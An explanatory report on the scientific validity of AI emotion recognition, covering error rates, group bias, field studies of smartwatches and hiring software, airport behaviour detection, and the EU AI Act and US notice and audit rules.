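The call centre's flags can still be useful for comparing groups, like the count of smiles at a comedy. Suppose the number of angry callers doubles from 50 to 100 after the company raises its prices. With the same error rates, the system flags 80 angry callers and 90 others. The rise from 135 flags to 170 correctly shows that more customers are angry, although 53 percent of the flags are still wrong.

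The company can even work out how many customers are angry if it knows the error rates. The system flags 10 percent of callers who aren't angry and 80 percent of those who are, so:

share flagged = 0.10 + 0.70 × share angry

If the system flags 170 of 1,000 callers, the share who are angry is 0.07/0.70, or 10 percent. This figure is good enough to judge how callers reacted to a price rise, but it can't be used to decide which of the 170 to call back or whether one clerk upset one customer.

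The calculation also assumes that the error rates stay the same. If the company's new telephone equipment changes the sound of calls and raises the rate of wrong flags from 10 to 14 percent, 50 angry callers will produce 40 correct flags and 133 wrong ones. The total of 173 is about what a doubling of anger would produce.

Error rates can also differ between groups of people, and an overall score does not show this. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 callers speak like the people in the training recordings and 200 speak a dialect missing from those recordings. In both groups 5 percent of callers are angry, and the system correctly flags 80 percent of them. But it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the callers who are not angry in the first group and 30 percent in the second.

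| | Speakers like those in training | Dialect speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | 800 | 200 |
| Angry callers | 40 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong flags | 38 | 57 |
| Share of callers flagged | 9 percent | 33 percent |
| Share of flags that are right | 46 percent | 12 percent |

Over all 1,000 callers, the system still wrongly flags 95, and 30 percent of its flags are right, as before. The two groups are equally likely to be angry, but a manager who compared their flags would conclude that dialect speakers are nearly four times as likely to be.

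The numbers are invented, but researchers have reason to look for such differences. People interpret foreign faces and voices less accurately than those of their own group, so annotators may label them less accurately too. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* examines such differences for a dialect of English, and *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines them for age.

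Balanced training data, such as Schuhmann and colleagues' faces, solves only part of the problem. If annotators hear anger more readily in one dialect, they will label too many of its speakers as angry, and software that learns to do the same will score highly against their labels. Researchers can find this bias only by comparing the labels with something else, such as the speakers' own reports of what they felt, separately for each group.

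### What the categories put into the results

Some researchers have hoped that machine learning would settle the dispute between theories of basic and constructed emotion by finding emotions in the data without a theory. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025), for example, compared patterns inside language models, including a multimodal one, with human ratings of 34 emotion categories and 14 scales such as valence. One component of the multimodal model was associated with anxiety, excitement and fear, and individual components often matched both categories and scales. The paper presents this as a "computational reconciliation" of the views that emotions are categories and that they are positions on scales.

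However, the models did not discover the 34 categories. The researchers compared the models with ratings that people had already given as categories and scales, so the comparison could hardly have found anything else. Language models also learn from what people write, and people write about anger and fear as separate things, so the result may reflect how people describe emotions more than the emotions themselves. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* similarly notes that being able to arrange a model's answers on scales of valence and arousal does not establish that the model represents emotion in that way.

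Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, tested how much such starting assumptions matter. An earlier study had matched patterns in individual people's brains to average ratings of 34 emotion categories. Westlin and colleagues reanalysed its data without assuming that each category has its own pattern. They did not find the original matches, and the patterns varied a good deal from person to person.

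Barrett is one of the researchers, and her theory predicts the result. By the paper's own reasoning, her assumptions could have shaped this analysis just as the earlier team's assumptions shaped theirs. Westlin and colleagues in effect accept this, since they recommend taking a hypothesis seriously only once several methods of analysis support it.

A program that learns to copy annotators who sort faces into six emotions will sort new faces into the same six. Annotators could also sort the faces by star sign, using whatever cues they associate with a Leo or a Virgo, and a program might learn to copy that too. Its high score would show that the annotators were consistent, but it would not be evidence for astrology.

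In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mistake in research that uses software to measure qualities of texts, such as creativity. Researchers name an easily calculated quantity after the quality they care about, without checking that it measures that quality. The paper's remedies come from psychological testing. A measure should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), should not simply follow something irrelevant, such as a text's length or topic (discriminant validity), and should separate cases that experts already agree are high or low.

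Li and colleagues designed these checks for text, but a buyer of emotion software could ask for equivalents. An anger score should be higher for callers who say they are angry, and perhaps for those who later close their accounts. It should not rise when a calm person reads out a telephone number over a bad line or in a regional accent. A supplier could run this last check in an afternoon with a few dozen volunteers.

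## Evidence from daily life and from systems in use

Software that scores well on labelled recordings may still fail in daily life, when people are bored, in a hurry or half asleep. Some researchers have measured people's bodies and feelings as they go about their day. Other evidence comes from organisations that have used emotion inference, or something close to it, on job applicants, customers and travellers.

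### Asking people what they feel during the day

In experience sampling, participants report what they are feeling several times a day when prompted by a phone. If they also wear sensors, researchers can compare each report with the sensor readings from the same moment. *Measuring affect dynamics* explains why these reports are better than ones people give later, which give too much weight to the last and most intense moments of an experience. The method has also shown that people report mixed emotions about a third of the time, which is a problem for software that returns a single label.

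Phone surveys of emotion usually question people at set or random times, when often little is happening. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (Hoemann, Khan and colleagues, 2020) instead used changes in people's heartbeats to time the questions. For about 14 eight-hour days, 52 people wore electrodes and motion sensors. When the time between their heartbeats changed by more than about a sixth of a second, and they hadn't recently moved or changed posture, a phone asked how pleasant and how activated they felt and what they would call the feeling. For someone whose heart was beating 60 times a minute, a change of that size could mean a rise to 72.

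The team analysed the 46 people who had at least 70 usable moments each. A program sorted each person's moments into recurring bodily patterns based on six measures of the heart, without using what the person had reported. It found 219 patterns in all, between three and eight per person.

Particular emotion words did not go with particular bodily patterns, as they should have if each emotion had its own bodily signature. On average, people had four or five patterns and used the same word for moments in two of them. The most common pattern, a slower heartbeat with more blood flow, went with "happy", "calm", "annoyed" and "bored". Pleasantness differed significantly between patterns for only two of the 46 people and activation for four, when chance alone would produce two or three for each. The patterns were more closely related to posture than to feelings.

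Barrett is one of the researchers, and the result fits the theory of constructed emotion. But most participants were students, often in class or at a desk, and few are likely to have been terrified or enraged. Hoemann and colleagues argue that such uniform conditions should have made the patterns more consistent. That is true of the situations, but it doesn't help if strong emotions were missing. The average participant used 37 different emotion words, and many of them came up too rarely to reveal a modest link. The study is stronger evidence against reading everyday moods from heart activity than against a bodily pattern for terror.

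### Smartwatch stress scores

Some watches already show their wearers a stress score. The Garmin Vivosmart 4 calculates its score, from 0 to 100, using heart rate, heart-rate variability and movement, but the details of the formula are secret. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, compared the watch's scores with reports from students in the Netherlands. For 85 days, the students received four prompts a day on their phones to rate statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7.

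The researchers averaged the watch's readings over the half hour around each answer, then compared them with that student's own average so that a naturally fast pulse did not count as stress. The standardised link in the table can be read like a correlation.

| Students' rating | Watch's measure | Students | Standardised link | Change in the watch's measure for each extra point in the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
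| Stress | Stress score | 730 | 0.026 | 0.5 points higher |
| Tiredness | "Body battery" score, 0 to 100 | 781 | −0.08 | 1.6 points lower |
| Quality of last night's sleep | Hours asleep | 709 | 0.26 | 20 minutes longer |

If a student went from feeling no stress to the highest possible rating, the watch's score would rise by only 3 points on average. The score was about 23 points higher at the evening survey than at the morning one. The estimated link between the score and how stressed people felt varied so much that for roughly a third of them the score would fall as they felt more stressed.

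The researchers matched the readings to the answers in 15 ways, and the results were similar each time. Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, told Leiden University (2025) that a fast heartbeat could mean someone is "afraid or excited, stressed or sexually aroused". The watch's formula may also help explain the results. About 57 percent of its raw scores were between 0 and 25, the range Garmin calls rest, and many were exactly 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the company wanted to avoid telling customers too often that they were stressed. The students' ratings had limits too, since one question can't cover everything people mean by stress, and the average answer was only 2.4 out of 7.

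*Are you stressed or just excited?*, a smaller study of 95 students over 28 days, found that Garmin's "Stress Score" was associated with moderate and strong positive emotions but not with negative ones, and it calls the name misleading. The review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* summarises another study in which heart rate alone was more closely associated with reported stress than Garmin's score was.

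Headlines such as "Your smartwatch is lying to you about stress levels" go too far, but TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* also goes too far in dismissing them as "pretty much baseless". Most people who see a high "stress" score will think it describes how they feel, and the score Siepe and colleagues tested was nearly useless for that purpose. However, a high reading may be correct about the body of someone who feels fine, and Siepe and colleagues accept that the score may still be useful for prediction. They also tested only one model, which came out around 2018 and which Garmin discontinued in 2022, according to Notebookcheck.

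New devices can appear much more accurate. *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)* (DeGeurin, 2025) describes a skin patch from Penn State University that identified the correct emotion 89 percent of the time in testing. The patch combines heart rate with skin temperature, sweat and blood oxygen, which may improve its accuracy. Its developers would need a study like the students' to find out how accurate it remains over a term of daily life.

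### The faces that babies see

A study published in November 2026 examined how often the exaggerated faces used in emotion research occur at home. The University of Kansas's *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* describes the work. Katie Hoemann, who also led the heart study, Jeffrey Girard and others searched monthly, hour-long home recordings of infants aged 6 to 17 months for exact matches to the faces that basic emotion theory predicts.

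The babies rarely saw a full face. When they did, the happy face was the most common match, at 12 percent of the time. *Longitudinal associations between parental mental health and the duration of visual attention*, a British study of parents and infants filmed at home, had similar results. Its coders recorded "Face not visible" most often, and rarely recorded expressions such as disgust and sadness.

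These recordings can't show how reliably the predicted faces accompany emotions, because nobody knows what the adults felt. Parents playing with a baby may seldom be angry, so a lack of scowls is unsurprising, and smiling 12 percent of the time is arguably a lot. The findings matter more for the specificity of software, because a camera in a home or shop would mostly record faces that are turned away, partly hidden or unlike any of the standard expressions, and a program that must choose from six emotions would label many of them anyway.

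### Job interviews

HireVue, an American company, sells software that assesses recorded job interviews. By early 2021 its platform had hosted more than 19 million of them, according to SHRM, an American association of human-resources professionals. Employers mostly used it for the first round of high-volume hiring. The software analysed applicants' answers, their speech and, until 2020, facial movements such as smiling or furrowing the brow. It then sorted applicants into tiers by their predicted likelihood of success in the job.

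The privacy organisation EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about HireVue. EPIC lists "intonation", "inflection" and "emotions" among the data that HireVue claimed to collect, and EPIC (2021) says that HireVue's claims to measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence" are unproven.

HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021. *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), a post by the company's chief data scientist, explains that for most jobs visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than the other parts of the assessment. Non-verbal data added little once the software had analysed the words. Facial movements did correlate with performance in some customer-facing jobs, where smiling may be part of the work. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told SHRM that the feature was no longer worth the public concern it caused.

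HireVue had at least compared its software with job performance rather than annotators' opinions. Its finding that words mattered most fits El-Tawil and colleagues' results with speech. But the company did this research itself, and a correlation with job performance would not show that the software had read anyone's emotions. An outside audit that HireVue published at the same time examined the fairness of one pre-built assessment. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics, told SHRM that facial analysis had never been independently validated as a predictor of success in a job.

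### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft sold developers a Face service that could estimate a person's emotion from a photograph, and the developers decided how to use the estimate. Microsoft closed this feature to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing ones until 30 June 2023 to stop using it.

The company acted partly because experts did not agree on a definition of emotion, and because the link between facial expression and emotional state did not generalise across uses, regions and groups of people. It also worried that customers could use the results to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. The announcement contains no error rates, so customers who had relied on the feature could not tell from it how many past results had been wrong.

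Microsoft also withdrew its smile detector, although observers can check whether someone is smiling. It kept these features for tools such as Seeing AI, an app for people with disabilities. A blind user who learns that a friend is smiling can also consider the friend's words and tone of voice, and nobody loses a job if the app is wrong.

### Stations, call centres and new products

In 2022 Network Rail, the government-owned company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, began a trial of AI cameras at major stations. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained documents about the trial through a freedom of information request, and its *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) lists Euston, Waterloo and Manchester Piccadilly among the eight stations. The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*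 reports that the system could assess whether a passenger was happy, sad or angry, and that the documents mention using the data to "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

Network Rail denied that it had analysed emotions. Railnews' *Network Rail admits AI passenger scans* (2024) adds that the system sent images to Amazon's Rekognition software to record demographic details. The dispute has therefore been about whether the system inferred emotions, and the public knows nothing about how accurately it would have done so.

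Even an average for a whole station would be misleading if the error rates changed with the season. Commuters squinting into low winter sun might look angrier in January than in June, and a coffee shop that opened in between could seem to have improved their mood.

Call centres are the best place for field tests, because many already ask customers to rate their calls. A bank that ranks callers by anger, as Budapest Bank did, could ask a random sample of callers how they had felt, including callers its software had not flagged, and compare their answers with the rankings. Suppliers seldom publish such comparisons.

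Companies are putting emotion inference into more products. 第一财经's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes exhibits at an AI conference in July 2026. A ring monitored the wearer's emotional health, and another device turned a short speech into a "voice personality card". A tutoring system adjusts its wording and pace in response to the pupil's emotional ups and downs. The reporter found that background noise and chance variations in how people expressed themselves made the results less stable and accurate. If a tutoring system wrongly classes a pupil as frustrated and slows down, a single mistake does little harm, but the pupil may never learn why the lessons are slow.

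Regulators have been sceptical. In October 2022 the British Information Commissioner's Office warned organisations that emotion analysis was immature and might never work. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2025 that the technology relies on disputed assumptions about emotions and how to measure them. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines class smartwatch AI that detects feelings as high-risk, which would require providers to ensure it works accurately.

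### Airport officers trained to read behaviour

Years before most of these products existed, the US government tried something similar with human observers. From 2007, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained officers to look for behaviour that might reveal a dangerous passenger and pull people who showed it aside for extra screening. BuzzFeed reports that the suspicious signs included yawning, whistling, staring and throat clearing. By 2013 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and cost around $200 million a year, according to the Reason Foundation, an American think tank.

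The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2013), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the available evidence did not support using these signs to identify dangerous passengers. It reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years, in which people correctly detected deception from behaviour 54 percent of the time, at or slightly above chance. The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, had run its own validation study in 2011, but GAO found it too flawed to show that the signs worked.

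If an observer correctly judges 54 percent of liars and 54 percent of honest people, their judgment that someone is lying multiplies the odds that the person is lying by only 54/46, or about 1.2. If one passenger in a million is dangerous and officers identify dangerous passengers with the same accuracy, a passenger they pick out has about a 1.2 in a million chance of being dangerous.

The auditors returned to the programme in 2017 and checked the evidence for each of its 36 indicators. Wandr.me's *US GAO says TSA BDO program is BS*, a travel blog post, quotes their results. Of the 178 sources the TSA had cited, only three were valid evidence. Those three supported eight indicators, and the other 28 had no valid evidence. Techdirt's *There Is Simply No Scientific Backing For TSA's Behavioral Detection Program* quotes a source from the audit that describes indicators police use to spot suicide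 bombers as "vague, contradictory, and so broad as to be useless".

The department defended the programme, citing a 2013 report in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found some value in behavioural signs as part of a larger system. The objection deserves some weight, because many experiments on lying use volunteers with little to lose, and a real attacker might be more nervous. The programme also differed from emotion-recognition software, since its officers were people and were looking for bad intentions, which are harder to infer than emotions. But it depended on the same kind of reverse inference, and the TSA had used it on travellers for years before having good evidence that it worked.

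Such programmes are also hard to evaluate while they run. Officers search the passengers they pick out and learn little about the rest, so they can't count how many dangerous people they missed. Similarly, a bank that calls back only the customers flagged as angry can't count how many angry customers it missed.

### Why so little field evidence is public

Few organisations that sell or use emotion inference systems publish tests comparing the systems' inferences with what the people being analysed say they feel. The lack of published tests doesn't show that the systems fail, because companies may treat their results as trade secrets and many customers may never ask for them. HireVue's research shows that a company can know a good deal about its software before the public does.

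The silence is still weak evidence against the strongest claims, since a supplier whose software reliably matched what callers said they felt would have good reason to advertise it. The daily-life studies give a more direct reason for doubt, but only about inferring emotions from heart measurements. They don't show how well software would infer emotions from a voice or a face over three months, so the watch's near-zero result can't be used to estimate performance in a call centre.

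An organization that uses emotion-recognition software could test it fairly cheaply. It could run the software for a month without acting on the results, ask a random sample of people what they felt, and publish how often their answers matched the software's, separately for different groups. Until it does, it has no grounds for telling a particular customer or employee what they felt.

### Drowsy drivers and other coarse signals

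Drowsiness is a bodily state, not an emotion, but cameras that monitor drivers for it provide the strongest support for this kind of technology. The European Union has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024. Some systems track steering, and others film the driver's eyes. A common measure is the share of each minute that the eyelids cover at least 80 percent of the pupils.

A system that detects a driver's closed eyes needs much less inference than one that detects anger, because closed eyes are dangerous whatever the driver feels. Researchers can test it against events that don't depend on the driver's face, such as drifting out of the lane in a simulator. The choice of signal still matters, since the watch's "body battery" was only weakly related to how tired the students felt.

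Errors also do little harm. A false alarm is only an unnecessary chime, and the driver can tell at once that it is wrong. The system may still work badly for people who wear sunglasses or have naturally narrow eyes, and frequent false alarms would lead them to ignore it. If an employer used the same alarms to decide which drivers to dismiss, each error would do far more harm, and the driver might never get the chance to dispute it.

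## What the law requires people to be told, and whether they are told

A customer can dispute the label "angry" only if she knows that software has given it to her. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to tell people when they use emotion inference on them. The notice need only say that the software is in use, not how often it is wrong. Data protection law and some American laws require more information, though not error rates. Evidence on whether organisations obey such laws comes mainly from the case of a Hungarian bank that was fined and from New York City's rules on hiring software.

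### Who must inform whom, and when

Article 50(3) of the AI Act binds deployers, which use AI systems, rather than providers, which develop them and put them on the market. If a bank buys software that infers emotions from voices, the bank must inform its callers, not the software company. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the deployer as the bank itself, so a clerk who sees the software's emotion scores has no separate duty to mention them. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

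The bank must inform each person whose voice the software analyses, including children, by the time they are first exposed to it. If a customer hands the phone to her husband halfway through a call, that is his first exposure, and he won't have heard an announcement made at the start.

The Commission lets the deployer choose how to inform people. A notice can be written, spoken or shown as an icon, depending on the place, the people and the length of the exposure. A bank could add a sentence to its recorded greeting, while a railway station might need a sign at every entrance. People must be able to notice the information easily, understand it and tell it apart from its surroundings. A clause in the terms of use or a line hidden under layers of menus doesn't meet this requirement.

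National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, enforce the rule. Anyone who believes a deployer has broken it can complain to them. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

Budapest Bank's software ran at night, hours after customers had hung up, so a rule limited to live analysis would not have covered it. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the duty to inform people also applies to later analysis, because its purpose is to make people aware of systems that can intrude on their privacy. Later analysis makes it harder to inform people in time. A bank that plans to analyse calls overnight can tell callers at the start of each call. If it buys the software in March and wants to analyse January's recordings, it would presumably have to contact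 the January callers first. The guidelines don't discuss that situation.

Police are partly exempt, because organisations need not tell people about emotion inference that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, as long as there are safeguards for other people's rights. This exception is looser than the ones for other kinds of AI. Police need a law that explicitly authorises them to use a chatbot without saying it is one, whereas they can infer emotions without notice if the general rules on police powers allow it. A supermarket that films customers to spot nervous shoplifters has no police powers, so it would apparently still need to put up a sign.

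The Act also exempts purely personal use. Someone who wears smart glasses that infer emotions at a dinner party has no duty under Article 50(3) to tell the other guests, but a salesman who wears the same glasses to a client meeting must tell the client. The Act does not cover systems that scientists develop and use only for research, although research ethics and data protection law still apply.

### What the notice can leave out

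Under the AI Act, a deployer must tell people exposed to an emotion recognition system that it is operating. The European Commission says the deployer does not have to give its reasons for using the system. The Commission's explanation of the duty covers the content, recipients, means and timing of the notice but does not mention accuracy. The deployer therefore does not have to tell people what the provider tested the system against, how often it is wrong, or for whom.

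A sign reading "This shop uses AI to recognise customers' emotions" would meet the legal requirement if people could easily see and understand it. It would also be misleading, because customers could reasonably conclude that the cameras can recognise emotions. One of the Commission's examples has the same flaw. In it, a pop-up message before a computer game informs players that the game records their faces, "capturing their emotions". A more accurate message would be that the game films players' faces and guesses their emotions, often wrongly.

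The Commission says people should know when they are talking to a chatbot so that they can judge how far to trust its answers. For emotion inference, the only purpose it gives for the notice is to make people aware of a possible intrusion on their privacy. This makes some sense, because callers rarely see their scores and so have no output to trust or distrust. The clerk who calls an "angry" customer back does see the score, but Article 50(3) is not meant to inform the clerk.

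A notice doesn't make the inference lawful either. An employer who puts up a sign about a forbidden system is still breaking the law, and a shop with a clear sign still needs a legal basis under data protection law to process its customers' data.

### Voices, words and smiles

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first issued in February 2025, interpret biometric data broadly, to include faces, voices, gestures, ways of walking or typing, heartbeats and brain activity. Data protection law treats data as biometric only if they can confirm who someone is, but the AI Act has no such condition, so it covers a system that scores an anonymous caller's voice for emotion.

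Text on its own is not biometric, so a bank that runs customers' emails through a language model to find the angry ones has no duty to give notice under Article 50(3). A system that transcribes phone calls and analyses only the transcript is a harder case. Its input is a voice, but it draws the inference from words, so a provider could argue that the definition doesn't apply.

This boundary fits poorly with the evidence on accuracy. In both El-Tawil and colleagues' tests and HireVue's research, words were the most useful signal. Yet the duty covers a bank that analyses tone of voice but not one that analyses written complaints, though the second may learn more about how its customers feel. One can defend the distinction on privacy grounds, because people who write to a bank expect somebody to read their words, while callers may not expect a program to measure the pitch of their voices.

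The Act also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so cameras that detect drowsiness in drivers are not emotion recognition systems. Systems that only detect an obvious expression or gesture do not count either. The Commission's example is a broadcaster that uses software to count how often its newsreaders smile. If the software infers from the smile that the newsreader is happy, it becomes emotion recognition.

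This distinction gives providers a reason to describe their products more accurately. A provider whose software reports "raised voice" instead of "anger" may fall outside the rules if nobody uses the result to infer an emotion. Calling the output an "angry attitude" doesn't exempt the software, because the Commission counts attitudes as emotions for this purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives more examples. Software that estimates callers' satisfaction from tone, pitch and volume counts as emotion recognition even if the company wants the results only for statistics. So does a system that scans a concert audience for aggression, and so does a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the result. The law therefore makes no exception for averages over many people, which the evidence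 supports much better than labels for individuals.

The Commission published these guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, and they were still a draft on its website after the notice duty had begun. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a post by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The July guidelines on transparency refer readers to the high-risk guidelines for a detailed explanation of what an emotion recognition system is, so since August deployers have had to comply with a notice duty whose scope the Commission has explained in full only in a draft.

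### The ban at work and in education

The EU went further than requiring notice in workplaces and educational institutions. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of systems that infer people's emotions there, except for medical or safety reasons.

The reasons are in *Recital 44*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's website. It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, including their limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These shortcomings correspond to three of the four tests that Barrett and colleagues set out in their 2019 review. The recital doesn't mention the fourth, validity. The Commission's guidelines on the ban cite the review by way of an article from the American Civil Liberties Union.

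The recital bases the ban on the power that employers and schools have over the people they analyse, as well as on weak science. Weak science alone would justify a ban everywhere, because the software works no better in a shop than in an office. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) criticises lawmakers for accepting the scientific doubts but prohibiting emotion recognition in only a few settings.

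In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission counts shops, cars and video calls as workplaces, and says the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Employers in the EU are therefore not allowed to use emotion inference in job interviews, even if they tell the applicants.

A call centre may track its customers' emotions, for instance to help agents cope with angry callers, but it may not track its agents' emotions. Both voices are on the same call, so the software has to separate them. An employer may also use emotion inference to train staff, as long as the results don't reach the human resources department or affect anyone's assessment or promotion.

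Budapest Bank used its results to rate call handlers. If a bank infers only customers' emotions and then marks down a handler whose callers often sound angry, the guidelines leave it unclear whether the ban applies, because the bank hasn't inferred the handler's emotions, though wrong labels still harm the handler.

In education, the ban covers applicants as well as students, at institutions of every level, including online courses. A school may not use software to infer whether pupils are interested or attentive. It may track where students look during an online exam to catch cheating, but it may not use this to infer how anxious they are. A language-learning app that infers emotions is legal if somebody uses it at home, but illegal if a school requires its pupils to use it. The same distinction would apply in Europe to the tutoring system shown at the Chinese AI conference, which adjusts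 lessons to the pupil's emotions.

The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly:

- Medical use means therapy with certified medical devices, or help for people with disabilities, such as an autistic employee who wants support in understanding colleagues' emotions. General monitoring of stress, burnout, depression or job satisfaction is not included.
- Safety means protecting life and health. A company could monitor the concentration of workers who handle dangerous chemicals, but it could not look for emotional signs of theft.

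In both cases the employer must show an explicit need, check whether a less intrusive method would work, and use the data for no other purpose. The Commission also suggests getting a written expert opinion first. Neither exception sets a minimum accuracy, though an inaccurate system could hardly be necessary for safety.

### Notice now, accuracy later

Emotion recognition systems that the ban doesn't cover are "high-risk" under the AI Act. Their providers will have to keep technical documentation, manage risks, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, together with the notice duty, but lawmakers postponed them less than a month before.

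The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the group of high-risk uses that includes emotion recognition until 2 December 2027. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check compliance. Lawmakers left the date for Article 50(3) unchanged.

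| Date | What applies to emotion recognition |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban in workplaces and education |
| 2 August 2026 | Notice to the people exposed |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including accuracy and documentation |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

For 16 months, therefore, a company must tell people that it is inferring their emotions, but the provider of the system has no duty under the AI Act to show that the inference works. For some systems this could continue indefinitely. Except for those intended for public authorities, systems already on the market before December 2027 will be subject to the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after that date. A call centre that installs voice-analysis software in 2026 could still be using it in 2032 without the provider ever having had to meet the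 accuracy requirements. The notice duty has no exemption for older systems.

Data protection and consumer law still apply during the delay, and buyers can ask for test results before 2027.

Once the high-risk duties apply, the Act will require something close to a validity disclosure. Under Article 13, a provider must supply instructions for use that include the system's accuracy, the measure used to calculate it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. These instructions go to the deployer, such as a bank, and Article 50(3) won't require the bank to tell callers how often the software is wrong.

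The declared figure may also be less informative than it looks. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify whether the software must match annotators' opinions or people's reports of what they felt.

Customers may be able to find the figures themselves, because providers will have to register most high-risk systems in a public EU database, together with their instructions for use. But customers would need to know the product's name, which the notice doesn't have to include.

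From December 2027, deployers that use a high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must also tell those people that they are subject to it. The European Commission notes that deployers can combine this notice with the one under Article 50(3). A bank's customer might then learn both that the bank infers her emotions and that the result affects how it treats her.

### What data protection law adds

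The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and requires organisations to tell people more than Article 50(3) of the AI Act does. An organisation that collects data about somebody has to explain the purpose, the legal basis, the person's rights and how long it will keep the data. The rights include seeing the data, having errors corrected and, in many cases, objecting to its use. A bank that infers emotions to decide whom to call back must state that purpose under the GDPR, even though the AI Act doesn't require it.

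The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. A customer who learns that the bank has recorded her as angry could ask for a correction. She would struggle to prove that she was calm, and the bank could answer that it had recorded only an estimate of how she sounded.

When a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the GDPR entitles the people affected to meaningful information about the logic involved. This could help someone refused a loan by software. It would probably not have helped Budapest Bank's customers, because employees chose which people on the software's list to call back, and a phone call is not a serious consequence. Even where the right applies, the GDPR doesn't expressly require the organisation to publish an error rate.

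Organisations usually put all this into a privacy notice several pages long. The AI Act requires the notice of emotion inference to be easy to distinguish from other information. The two laws work best together when people hear a short announcement on the phone and can read the details on a web page.

### Notice laws in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 50(3). The closest state law is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since January 2020, which applies to employers who use AI to analyse recorded interviews for jobs based in Illinois. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that AI may analyse the video, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate them, and obtain their consent. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days.

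This notice is more informative than the European one. An applicant might learn that the software evaluates facial expressions, and could then decide not to smile nervously or not to apply. But an employer could comply by explaining that "the software compares your expressions and answers with those of successful employees", without indicating whether the method works. The law also doesn't define "artificial intelligence" or set a penalty for violations.

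Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has also required employers to notify people when they use AI in decisions about hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The law, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, covers AI in general. An employer who infers workers' emotions only to improve the atmosphere in the office might not have to tell them, although the same use would be illegal in the EU.

An older Illinois law has had more effect on companies' behaviour. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before collecting a scan of somebody's face geometry or a voiceprint. People can sue under it for at least $1,000 per negligent violation, and many have. It could apply to emotion software that maps faces, but it covers the collection of the data, not the conclusions a company draws from them.

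New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, regulates software that scores or classifies job applicants. At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must notify applicants who live in the city and list the qualifications and characteristics the software will assess. The employer must also have an independent auditor examine the software every year and must publish a summary of the results.

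The audit tests for bias by comparing how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If the software passes 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

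The impact ratio does not measure validity. A program that ignored the interviews and passed 30 percent of applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 for every group, so an employer could publish a very good audit result for software that was useless for choosing staff. Disclosing validity would require comparing the software's results with something outside it, such as how well the people it selected did the job.

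| Rule | Who receives the information | What they learn | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(3) | Everyone exposed to the system | That the system is in operation | Not required |
| GDPR | People whose data the organisation uses | Purpose, legal basis, storage period and rights | Not expressly required |
| Illinois video-interview law | Job applicants | That AI may analyse the interview, how it works and what it evaluates | Not required |
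| New York City Local Law 144 | Job applicants, and the public for the audit | Use of the software, the characteristics it assesses and selection rates by group | Not required |
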